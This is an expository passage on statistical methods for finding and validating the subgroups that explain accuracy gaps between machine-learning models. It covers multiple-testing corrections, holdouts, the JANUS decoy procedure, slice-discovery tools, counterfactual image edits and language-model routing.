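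Once they corrected the selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, it fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the type of picture, so only the finding about picture type was real. The holdout therefore has to be set aside before the search starts. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 42% of them, though they do not think all of these papers' main claims are wrong.

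A slice built around a real effect can also mislead, because noise affects which borderline examples it includes. In another of their simulations, a brain region responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They marked out the region by comparing A with D, with a proper correction for multiple tests. When they then compared A with B on the same data, the region seemed to respond more to A in 20 of 100 runs, although the test's false-positive rate was set at 5%. Adjusting the brightness cut-off for "night" until the gap is largest introduces the same kind of error.

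### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest protection is to write down the properties, including their exact cut-offs, before anyone sees the margins. This works only if the list then stays fixed, and the analyst still has to correct for the number of properties on it.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With forty properties, a p-value must be below 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125. The chance of one or more false findings is then at most 5%, even if the properties overlap, as long as the analyst counts every property tried. Holm's method gives the same guarantee with no extra assumptions and never finds fewer significant properties. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 40, the next with 0.05 / 39, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold.

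Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that this is often stricter than necessary. They proposed limiting the expected share of false findings among all the findings. Their procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\, q$$

where *q* is the tolerated share. The analyst reports that property and all those with smaller p-values.

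Benjamini and Hochberg's example is a trial comparing two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. Nine of the p-values were below 0.05, and the four smallest were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095. Only the first three are significant under Bonferroni's limit of 0.0033, and Holm's method gives the same result. The fourth was for the reduction in deaths, the most important outcome. It is also significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg method with *q* = 0.05, where its limit is 4/15 × 0.05 = 0.013.

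Their proof assumes independent tests, though later work has relaxed this to allow some kinds of dependence. Properties such as "night" and "blurred" overlap, so the analyst should check that assumption. The guarantee also applies to the whole list of findings, so it no longer holds if the analyst reports only the three most interesting of twenty.

A permutation test based on the largest statistic accounts for overlap between slices. The analyst shuffles the margins across the photographs, keeping the properties fixed, then recalculates every slice's gap difference divided by its standard error and records the largest absolute value. After 10,000 shuffles, a slice in the original data counts as significant if its absolute ratio exceeds the largest value in 95% of them. If the forty properties were really ten groups of near-duplicates, the cut-off would be close to 2.8 standard errors, compared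 with 3.2 for Bonferroni. *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016) gives this use of dependence as the main reason the approach is less conservative.

Shuffling relies on the margins being interchangeable when no property matters. According to *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011), the method always controls false findings in that case. When some properties do matter, one sufficient condition for this control is that their effects don't change how the statistics for the irrelevant properties vary.

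### Testing on examples that the search never used

A test on held-out examples can be valid however the analyst searched for the slice, even if nobody recorded the search. The analyst might search 5,000 of the photographs and test the best candidates on the other 5,000. The two halves must be independent, so all pictures of one scene belong in the same half. The analyst must also be able to assign a holdout photograph to a slice without using either model's result on it. If the analyst looks at the holdout, changes a cut-off and tests again, the holdout becomes search data.

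Splitting a slice of 1,000 photographs leaves only 500 in each half, which reduces precision. The table shows how much precision the split loses for a slice with typical margins.

| Test | Measured gap difference needed | True gap difference found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One property, fixed in advance | 2.4 points | 3.5 points |
| 40 properties, Bonferroni | 4.0 points | 5.1 points |
| 1,000 properties, Bonferroni | 5.1 points | 6.1 points |
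| Holdout of half the data, one candidate | 3.5 points | 4.9 points |
| Holdout of half the data, five candidates, Bonferroni | 4.5 points | 6.0 points |

The holdout rows don't account for the risk that the search half misses the slice. For a fixed list of forty properties, it is therefore usually better to test them all on the full test set, with a correction for multiple comparisons, than to test five candidates on a holdout. The holdout is better when the list has thousands of properties or when the candidates come from looking through photographs.

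Only new photographs can show whether the pattern holds for the slice in general. Rerunning the models on the same photographs removes the luck of a single run, but if a slice of 25 photographs happens to contain scenes that suit the new model, every rerun will show the same pattern.

#### Inference conditional on selection

Another approach searches and tests on all the data, then adjusts the calculation for the search. Suppose the best of several independent, equally precise slices is 3.0 standard errors above zero and the runner-up is 1.5 above. The probability that a slice with no real difference would reach 3.0, given that it had to exceed 1.5 to be selected, is 0.00135 / 0.0668, or 2%. If the runner-up is at 2.9, the probability is 72%. A slice that barely won therefore provides almost no evidence of a real difference, because it needed a score nearly that high just to be selected.

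For the same reason, the intervals from this method can be extremely wide, and Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that the average width is infinite. The method also needs an exactly specified selection rule, and usually a known variance and roughly normal estimates. They still prefer this method's guarantee to Bonferroni's. In one of their simulations, 90% Bonferroni intervals contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the search had picked the wrong winner.

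Adding a little random noise to the search leaves more information for the test. In a simulation with trees, this gave narrower intervals than sample splitting for groups of the same quality. But each search method needs its own derivation, and most analysts will find a holdout easier.

### A test with decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) combined shuffled properties with a holdout in a procedure called JANUS, and used it to audit the errors of one language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. JANUS starts from a fixed list of yes/no properties and splits the examples into a search half and a holdout. For each property, it calculates the model's error rate on examples with the property minus its error rate on examples without it.

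A decoy is a real property whose yes/no labels the program has shuffled across the examples. It covers as many examples as the original but has no connection with the errors. With *L* real properties and *K* decoys, let *R* be the number of real properties whose error difference is at least *τ* in either direction, and *D* the number of decoys that reach it. The estimated share of false findings is

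$$\frac{(L/K) \times D(\tau)}{\max(1, R(\tau))}$$

JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this share is 10% or less. It reports a property only if the holdout difference has the same sign and is at least 10 points, and there are enough examples on both sides.

#### What it found

In the first audit, the researchers wrote 160 questions that asked for a renewal code in a document full of linked tables. Some questions needed only one lookup, while others required following a chain from project to vendor to subsidiary to code. The model answered 102 correctly, and JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties.

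| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Difference in search half | Difference in holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain of lookups | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 points | +48 points |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 points | +42 points |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusable rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 points | +34 points |
| Long chain, confusable rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 points | +42 points |
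| Long chain, tables as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 points | +30 points |
| Needed rows near the ends of tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 points | −30 points |

The first five rows all include the long chain, so they are one pattern. In several errors, the model gave a vendor or subsidiary key from partway along the chain instead of the final code. The three largest differences in the search half shrank on the holdout.

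The other audits used public tests. MuSiQue's questions require facts from several paragraphs, and the model got 84 of 150 right. LongBench v2 tests reading of long documents. Only 115 of its 503 questions were short enough to use, and the model got 56 of those right. JANUS confirmed none of the 7 properties on MuSiQue or the 41 on LongBench v2.

SliceLine, a program that searches for combinations of properties with high error rates, returned groups on both tests. Their error rates were 55% to 57% on MuSiQue, compared with 44% overall, and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2, compared with 51% overall. These groups may be real or due to chance. JANUS's result doesn't rule them out, because it tested mostly single properties and none of SliceLine's combinations.

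In an earlier version of the LongBench audit, 20 of 34 properties had an error difference of at least 10 points in the search half, but only one had a larger difference than 95% of the decoys. That property's difference shrank from 36 points in the search half to 5 on the holdout.

#### How often it is wrong

The researchers then shuffled the model's errors 50,000 times to measure how often JANUS reported a pattern when none was real. For comparison, they ran Benjamini–Hochberg with the same holdout check. In a separate simulation, they added one real pattern and counted how often JANUS confirmed it.

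| Audit | False report, JANUS | False report, Benjamini–Hochberg | True 15-point difference confirmed by JANUS | True difference needed for about 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup questions | 3.3% | 1.4% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 2.6% | 1.6% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

The false reports on LongBench v2 come largely from having too few decoys. If 41 real properties and 100 decoys are all noise, a real property has the largest difference about 41/141 = 29% of the time. No decoy then reaches a threshold set at that difference, so the estimated share of false findings is zero and the property goes on to the holdout. In the simulation, at least one property passed this stage 23% of the time. Raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut the rate of confirmed false findings from 8.4% to 3.7%.

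The test had very low power, meaning it had little chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. JANUS confirmed a 5-point difference at most 1.0% of the time and a 10-point difference at most 3.7%. In the LongBench setting, it confirmed a real 15-point difference less often than it reported a pattern in pure noise, although the two simulations were built somewhat differently. A single confirmed pattern from such an audit would also have been weak evidence.

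On the real audits, Benjamini–Hochberg with *q* = 0.10 selected the same six properties, and it selected none on the public tests. The largest-statistic test selected three of the six. Repantis and colleagues do not claim that decoys are better than standard tests. For a fixed list of yes/no properties, the standard permutation test with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction and a holdout seems better because it gave the same findings with fewer false reports.

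### From one model's errors to two models' margins

Using the procedure to compare two models requires several changes, including replacing the error with the margin. The error difference then becomes the gap difference, and its sign shows which model the property favours.

A property that predicts one model's errors may not explain the gap between two models. If both models failed on long chains of lookups, the margins there would be zero, and chain length would not explain any of the gap, however strongly it predicted errors. A list of one model's weaknesses can therefore suggest properties to test, but the two models still need to be compared on them.

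The shuffle must keep each photograph's margin intact. Shuffling the property labels does this automatically, but an analyst who shuffles the results instead must move both models' scores together. In the invented test set, shuffling each model's scores separately would make the two models disagree on about 31% of the photographs instead of 14%, and the noise in the gap would look about 1.5 times as large as it is.

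As in the largest-statistic test, the analyst should divide each gap difference by its standard error, for both real properties and decoys, because slices differ in size and in how often the models disagree.

The 10-point minimum on the holdout is too high when the overall gap is 2 points. The true night difference is exactly 10 points, so the night subgroup would fail that check about half the time, however many photographs the team collected. With a minimum of 5 points and 500 night photographs in the holdout, it would pass about 99% of the time. The team should choose the minimum before the search, based on how large a difference would change its decision.

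A useful property of a written answer may be hard to record as yes or no. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses a score from 0 to 100 instead, and splits the prompts into two sets. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the first set and proposes a difference between the two models. Another language model receives that proposal and one answer from the second set, with its source hidden, and scores how well the answer fits one model or the other. If the proposal describes only the 20 or so pairs, the scores should not separate the two models.

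### What a small audit can miss

Suppose the team had tested only 150 photographs, as many as in the MuSiQue audit, and 15 of them were taken at night. The standard error of the night difference would be about 12 points. A test of that one property would detect the true 10-point difference roughly 14% of the time, and a Bonferroni correction for forty properties would reduce this to about 1%. The team would almost certainly report no subgroup effect, even though night photographs account for more than half of the new model's lead.

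The 95% interval for the difference would extend about 23 points on either side of the estimate, so it could not rule out either a large advantage or a large disadvantage at night.

The team needs about 1,600 randomly drawn photographs for an 80% chance of detecting the night difference if night is the only property it tests, and about 3,400 if it tests forty properties with a Bonferroni correction. If it already suspects night, it can deliberately collect photographs from each group, and about 250 from the night and 250 from the day are enough.

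A team can also work out in advance which slices are too small to interpret. *PolyRoute* (2026), a test in twelve languages, uses a formula for the smallest gap between two systems that a paired test will detect 80% of the time at the 1% level:

$$\text{smallest detectable gap} \approx 3.42\,\sqrt{d/n}$$

Here *d* is the share of examples on which exactly one system is right, and *n* is the number of examples. With about 26 questions per language and a *d* of 0.25, two systems need a gap of 34 points. *PolyRoute* therefore does not rank systems by language. In the invented test set, where *d* is 0.14, a slice of 100 photographs needs a gap of about 13 points.

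## When a subgroup property explains the gap

If the night difference also appears in held-out data, the team will probably report that night photographs explain the new model's lead. That could mean that much of the lead comes from night photographs, or that time of day accounts for much of the variation in margins between photographs. It could also mean that the team can predict where the lead will appear in new data, or that darkness causes it. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

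### Share of the gap

Night photographs make up 10% of the invented test set and contribute 110 of the 200 net wins, or 55% of the gap. But a large share doesn't show that a property matters. Small objects contribute 120 net wins, or 60%, only because they appear in 60% of the photographs.

It is more useful to ask what the overall gap would be if the slice behaved like the rest of the data:

$$\text{overall gap} = \text{gap outside} + \text{slice's share of the examples} \times \text{gap difference}$$

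The overall gap is the daytime gap plus the share of night examples times the extra gap at night, or 1.0 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.0 points. If the night gap equaled the daytime gap, the total would be 1.0 point, so the night difference accounts for half of the lead. The gap is the same for small objects as for other objects, so object size accounts for none of it.

The share of the gap that comes from night photographs also depends on how common they are in the test set. If 40% of the test photographs were taken at night, the same two models would have a gap of 5.0 points, and night photographs would account for 4.4 of those points, or 88%.

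A slice's share of the gap can exceed 100% when another slice has a gap of the opposite sign. Suppose that on another set of 10,000 photographs, the new model has 300 more wins than losses indoors and 200 more losses than wins outdoors. The net is 100 wins, so the indoor share is 300% and the outdoor share is −200%. If the new model had 290 more losses than wins outdoors, the indoor share would be 3,000% with the same indoor results. Contributions in percentage points are easier to read. In the first case, indoor photographs add 3.0 points and outdoor photographs subtract 2.0.

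Even when all the gaps have the same sign, shares of overlapping slices can't be added together. Blurred photographs contribute 84 of the 200 net wins, or 42%, but 77 of those come from blurred night photographs, and blur itself makes no difference to the lead. Shares are also imprecise because each is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. The 95% interval for the 55% share runs from roughly 40% to 80%.

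### Variation between photographs

Time of day explains only about 0.6% of the variance in margins. The formula *w*(1 − *w*)*d*² from the discussion of *Model ChangeLists* gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.0009 for night, and the total variance is 0.1396.

Both this figure and the 55% are correct. The 55% is the share of the average gap that comes from night photographs, while the 0.6% measures how well time of day predicts the margin on individual photographs. The new model wins on 15.5% of the night photographs, loses on 4.5% and ties on the other 80%. Learning that a photograph was taken at night raises its expected margin from 0.02 to 0.11, but the most likely result is still a tie.

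Even a property that accounted for the entire gap would explain little variance. If the new model led by 20 points at night and tied with the old one in daylight, the overall gap would still be 2.0 points, and night would explain 2.6% of the variance.

A company whose cars drive mostly at night needs to know the gap between the models in each subgroup. An analyst who wants to know whether the search has accounted for most of the disagreements needs the share of variance explained. Here that share is 0.6%, so the search clearly has not accounted for most of them. Of the 1,400 photographs that only one model gets right, 1,200 were taken in daylight.

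A claim about variance explained should state whether the variance is between subgroup averages or between individual photographs. If the analyst groups the photographs by night and blur, the four average gaps are 11, 11, 1 and 1 points. Time of day explains all the variation between those averages but almost none of the variation between individual photographs.

### Prediction on new examples

To test whether "taken at night" predicts the gap, the team can collect 500 new night photographs and measure the gap on them. If the gap is stable, it should fall between about 6 and 16 points, allowing for chance differences between the old and new samples. The team also needs new daytime photographs, because a gap that had grown on both day and night photographs would pass this check too.

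This test is easy for night photographs because the camera records the time. But when software returns a cluster of images, someone first has to describe what the images have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often people get this right. They trained an image classifier to detect everyday objects and ran two slice-discovery tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, on the photographs of five of those objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. As a baseline, they showed people random photographs in which the classifier had missed the object.

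Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, a student saw 20 images and described the kind of photograph on which the classifier seemed to do badly. The researchers then looked for up to 40 photographs matching the description and measured the classifier's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than on photographs of the object in general.

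| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
| All | 51% (70 of 136) |

The students wrote 180 descriptions, but the researchers found enough matching photographs to check only 136. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The 35% for random errors is the baseline for the other figures, and it suggests that people can often guess without any tool what makes a photograph hard.

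The researchers also tested the common assumption that a slice is trustworthy if its images clearly belong together. Three students described each slice. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a student's description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all slices from the two tools. For 75% of the slices, at least one student described a different group from the others.

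Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools mislead people because they are designed to return images with many errors. A tool may return the ten snowy photographs that a classifier got wrong and leave out the fifty it got right, so the classifier appears to have a problem with snow. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore separates proposing a slice from checking it, and describes a tool designed to find every example that matches a written description. Slices chosen for their large margins can mislead in the same way.

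The study probably overstates how well the descriptions predict, because the matching photographs came from the same collection that the tools had searched, and some may have been in the original slice. The study is still more informative than asking people which tool they like. In the *HiBug2* (2025) user study, four practitioners chose between two tools on criteria such as how coherent and insightful the slices were, but their choices don't show whether their conclusions were right.

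#### Recovering slices that are already known

Researchers can test the tools without human participants by using datasets with known problem groups. In Waterbirds, for example, most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water, so classifiers tend to fail on the exceptions. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on four such datasets. For each known group, they took the discovered slice that matched it best and counted how many of the slice's ten most typical examples belonged to the group. The table shows the average share of examples that did, for models that first predict recognisable concepts, such as a bird's size, and then use them to choose a label.

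| Dataset | Known problem groups | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | K-means | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy makeup | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
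| MNIST-Sum | Two uncommon kinds of digit pair | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Judging a slice by ten typical examples can overstate how well it matches a known group. Domino scored 0.72 on Waterbirds, but only 17% of all the images in its matched slices belonged to the known groups, compared with 70% for CB-SLICE. CB-SLICE has an advantage here because it clusters only the examples the model got wrong. It also works only on models that predict concepts before making a final prediction.

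These scores depend heavily on the set-up. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a perfect 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues measured between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on the type of model. The choice of images may explain part of the difference. The official validation images don't have the usual link between bird and background, so Konforti and colleagues drew theirs from the training data.

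Zhang and colleagues also built a harder test from the errors of object detectors, which must locate objects as well as name them. Three experts wrote 21 descriptions of detection errors, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these descriptions and to 21 others for image segmentation. On the detection errors, Zhang and colleagues' own tool scored 0.73, HiBug2 scored 0.63, and adapted versions of two older tools scored 0.31 and 0.28. Real data would be harder still, because the researchers replaced every error outside the defined groups with a correct answer.

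Their tool tests a proposed property by scoring how well each object fits a description, and keeps the description only if errors become more common as the fit improves. "Very distant cars" failed this test because the trend was inconsistent. An analyst comparing two models could similarly sort the photographs by brightness and check whether the new model's lead grows steadily as they get darker.

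### Changing the property

A gap that recurs on new night photographs might still have nothing to do with darkness. Night photographs also contain more headlights and empty streets, and cameras use longer exposures at night. The analyst can adjust only for confounders that someone has recorded. Repantis and colleagues caution that a pattern confirmed on their holdout is an association and doesn't establish a cause. Their lookup questions provide stronger evidence of a cause, because the researchers built the documents and decided which ones needed the long chain of lookups.

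For photographs, the equivalent is to change the property and keep everything else the same. The team could darken 1,000 daytime photographs, run both models on the originals and the darkened copies, and calculate the average change in the margin:

$$\text{effect of darkening} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,m(\text{darkened } x) - m(x)\,\right]$$

If the gap rises from 1 point to about 11, darkness alone can produce the whole night difference. If it stays near 1, the cause is something else about night photographs. A rise to 4 points would mean darkness accounts for about 3 points of the 10-point difference. Each photograph serves as its own control, so headlights and empty streets can't distort the comparison. The standard error of the effect would be about 1.8 points at most if margins before and after darkening are not negatively correlated.

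The team should also look at each model's accuracy, because the gap could rise while both models get worse. If the baseline fell by 30 points on the darkened photographs and the new model by 20, the new model would be less affected by darkness but might still not be accurate enough for driving.

The evidence is stronger when edits both add and remove the suspected cause. *TRUE* (2026), a method for explaining language models' mistakes, adds a suspected cause of failure to problems a model solved and removes or simplifies it in problems the model got wrong. When an edit changes the right answer, the method recalculates it. For the photographs, the team would also brighten night scenes and check whether the new model's lead shrinks.

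#### How ModelDiff finds properties to change

An analyst needs a candidate property before running such an experiment. *MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to find candidates without starting from the examples on which two models disagree. It compares training methods instead of single models, so that random variation between training runs doesn't count as a difference. The aim is to find an edit that consistently changes the predictions of models trained one way but has little effect on models trained the other way.

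The method first estimates how much each training image influences each prediction. The researchers train many models on random subsets of the training data. For each test image, they fit a linear regression that predicts a model's score from the training images in its subset. The coefficients form a list of influences, one per training image.

For each test image, the comparison subtracts from the first method's list the part that points in the same direction as the second method's. This leaves the training images that matter only to the first method. Principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a large table of numbers, then identifies patterns that many test images share. A person looks at the test images that fit a pattern best, guesses what feature they have in common, and adds that feature to other images to test the guess.

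The table shows how much six such edits changed the models' average confidence in a label, in percentage points.

| Training methods compared (accuracy) | Feature added | Label | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With random cropping and flipping (89%), without (81%) | Spider web | Spider | +11 | +1 |
| Same | Yellow polka dots | Salamander | +14 | +2 |
| Pre-trained on ImageNet (89.1%), trained from scratch (63.9%) | Yellow square | Land bird | −4 | +12 |
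| Same | Human face in the background | Land bird | +4 | −1 |
| More random noise in training (93%), less (89%) | Black-and-white patch | Dog | +9 | +14 |
| Same | Two rectangles | Truck | +2 | +7 |

The first four edits clearly distinguish the methods. The black-and-white patch raised confidence in "dog" under both, so there they differ only in degree. The differences also grew when the researchers made the added features larger or more visible, as expected if the features cause them.

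These results are good evidence about what the models rely on, but they don't explain the accuracy gaps. Cropping and flipping raised accuracy by 8 points and also made the models more dependent on spider webs. Relying on webs might help with photographs of spiders and hurt with photographs of other animals on webs, but the experiments don't show how much either effect contributes to the 8 points. To find out, the analyst would have to remove webs from real test images and measure how much the gap changes.

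ModelDiff found similar patterns using only test images on which the two methods gave the same prediction. Those images are all ties in a comparison by right/wrong margins, so they provide no information there. The disadvantage is that the analyst has to train many models, although Shah and colleagues got similar patterns with a tenth as many. The analyst can't use the method on a model available only through a company's service.

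#### Unnatural edits

An edited image can be unlike anything a model would see in use. Photographs of real animals don't have a web pattern across the whole picture. A darkened daytime photograph has no headlights or long-exposure grain, and its shadows are in the wrong places. A model may respond to these oddities instead of the property the analyst meant to change. Shah and colleagues accept that it is easy to invent meaningless edits that separate any two models, such as changes too small for people to see, so they count an edit as informative only if it uses a feature that occurs naturally and that people would recognise.

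That requirement covers the feature but not the realism of the edited picture, so the team needs its own checks. It could run the photographs through the same editing software without changing the brightness, to see whether processing alone changes the gap. It could also compare the darkened photographs with real night photographs of similar scenes. The most convincing experiment would photograph the same streets from the same positions by day and by night. That would show the effect of night as a whole, including the headlights, while the darkened copies would isolate the effect of low light.

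### Choosing a model for each question

*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) shows how these meanings of "explains" differ in practice. Different language models fail on different questions, so a program called a router could do better than any single model by sending each question to a model that will answer it correctly. The paper cites a comparison of 21 routing methods in which even the best were 10 to 30 points behind a perfect choice of model for each question.

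To find out what the missed questions have in common, Lee gave 14 models 98 questions, each in English, Korean and Hindi, for a total of 294. The questions covered seven types of task, including mathematics, coding and following instructions. Lee ran every test twice with identical settings and a temperature of 0, but 221 of the 4,116 results (5.37%) still changed between right and wrong. One model's results never changed, while another's changed on 32 questions. Lee therefore counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right both times.

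| How the model is chosen | Correct answers out of 294 |
|---|---|
| Best single model for everything | 245 |
| Best model for each language | 248 |
| Best model for each type of task | 266 |
| Best model for each combination of task and language | 268 |
| Perfect choice for every question | 274 |

Choosing the best model for each question would gain 29 questions over the best single model. Choosing by type of task gains 21 of them, or 72% (19 of 31 with the first run alone). Seven of the other eight questions are about coding. Choosing by language as well leaves six, or 2.0% of all questions. Lee treats a remainder that small as indistinguishable from the noise floor, but the comparison is rough because the 5.37% floor is a share of model–question pairs, not of questions.

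One reason not to read the 72% as more than a share of the gap is that Lee picked the best model for each type of task on the same questions used to count the gain, which inflates the gain. Suppose that 14 equally good models each made unrelated mistakes on 20% of the questions. Picking the best of them on each group of 42 questions would beat the best single model by about 18 questions through luck alone. Real models share many of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but each group contains only 14 different questions in three languages, which makes it larger. Lee acknowledges the missing holdout and considers the set too small to divide.

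The second reason is that each type of task came from a single dataset. All the mathematics questions, for example, came from one collection, so Lee can't tell whether the models differ in how well they do mathematics or in how well they handle that collection's style. Separating the two would require at least two sources for each type of task.

Language doesn't have this problem, because the same question appears in all three languages. Translating a question is an experiment like darkening a photograph, and the result may be similarly unnatural. A language model translated most of the questions from English, so the translations may not resemble what Korean and Hindi speakers would ask. Three of the 14 instruction-following questions failed a check of their Hindi versions. Lee replaced two of them in every language, which may have made the set a little easier.

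A property can explain most of a gap without helping a router choose between the models, because a router benefits only from properties that change which model is better. In the invented test set, a perfect router would be right on 88% of photographs, 6 points more than the new model alone. Routing by time of day would gain none of those points, because the new model is better both at night and by day.

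### One model on two datasets

"Explaining the gap" can also mean explaining why one model does worse on one dataset than on another, which is a different problem. Suppose the baseline is right on 60% of the night photographs in the invented test set. The other counts then imply that it is right on 82.2% of the daytime photographs, and that the new model is right on 71% of the night photographs and 83.2% of the daytime ones. The table shows how the accuracy of both models changes if the share of night photographs rises and everything else stays the same.

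| | 10% night photographs | 40% night photographs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80.0% | 73.3% | −6.7 points |
| New model | 82.0% | 78.3% | −3.7 points |
| Gap | 2.0 points | 5.0 points | +3.0 points |

Both models in each column were tested on the same photographs, so the gap between them comes from how they perform on night and day photographs, not from the mix. Along each of the first two rows the model is the same, and the fall here comes entirely from the larger share of difficult photographs. A property that is hard for both models could produce a large fall between datasets and no gap between the models.

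The right answers for the same inputs can also change between datasets. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) separates this from a change in the inputs by replacing one part of the first dataset's distribution at a time with the second's and measuring how much accuracy changes at each step. In one case, a model that predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days was 70% accurate on patients in general and 53% on patients with heart failure, mostly because the mix of inputs was different. In another, a model trained to predict public health insurance in Nebraska was 84% accurate there and 66% in Louisiana, mostly because the relation between people's characteristics and their coverage was different, with income contributing the most.

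They also use a version of variance explained to measure how much each variable contributes to the change in performance. A proposed change in a variable scores highly only if it reproduces the change in performance in each group of people, not just on average. In the hospital data, almost every variable had a significantly different average among the heart failure patients. But two diagnoses related to drug or substance use had the highest estimated contributions, and most other variables contributed little or nothing.

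If a change in the mix of inputs causes a drop in performance, a team usually retrains the model on data reweighted to match the new population. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the team generally has to collect new labelled data.
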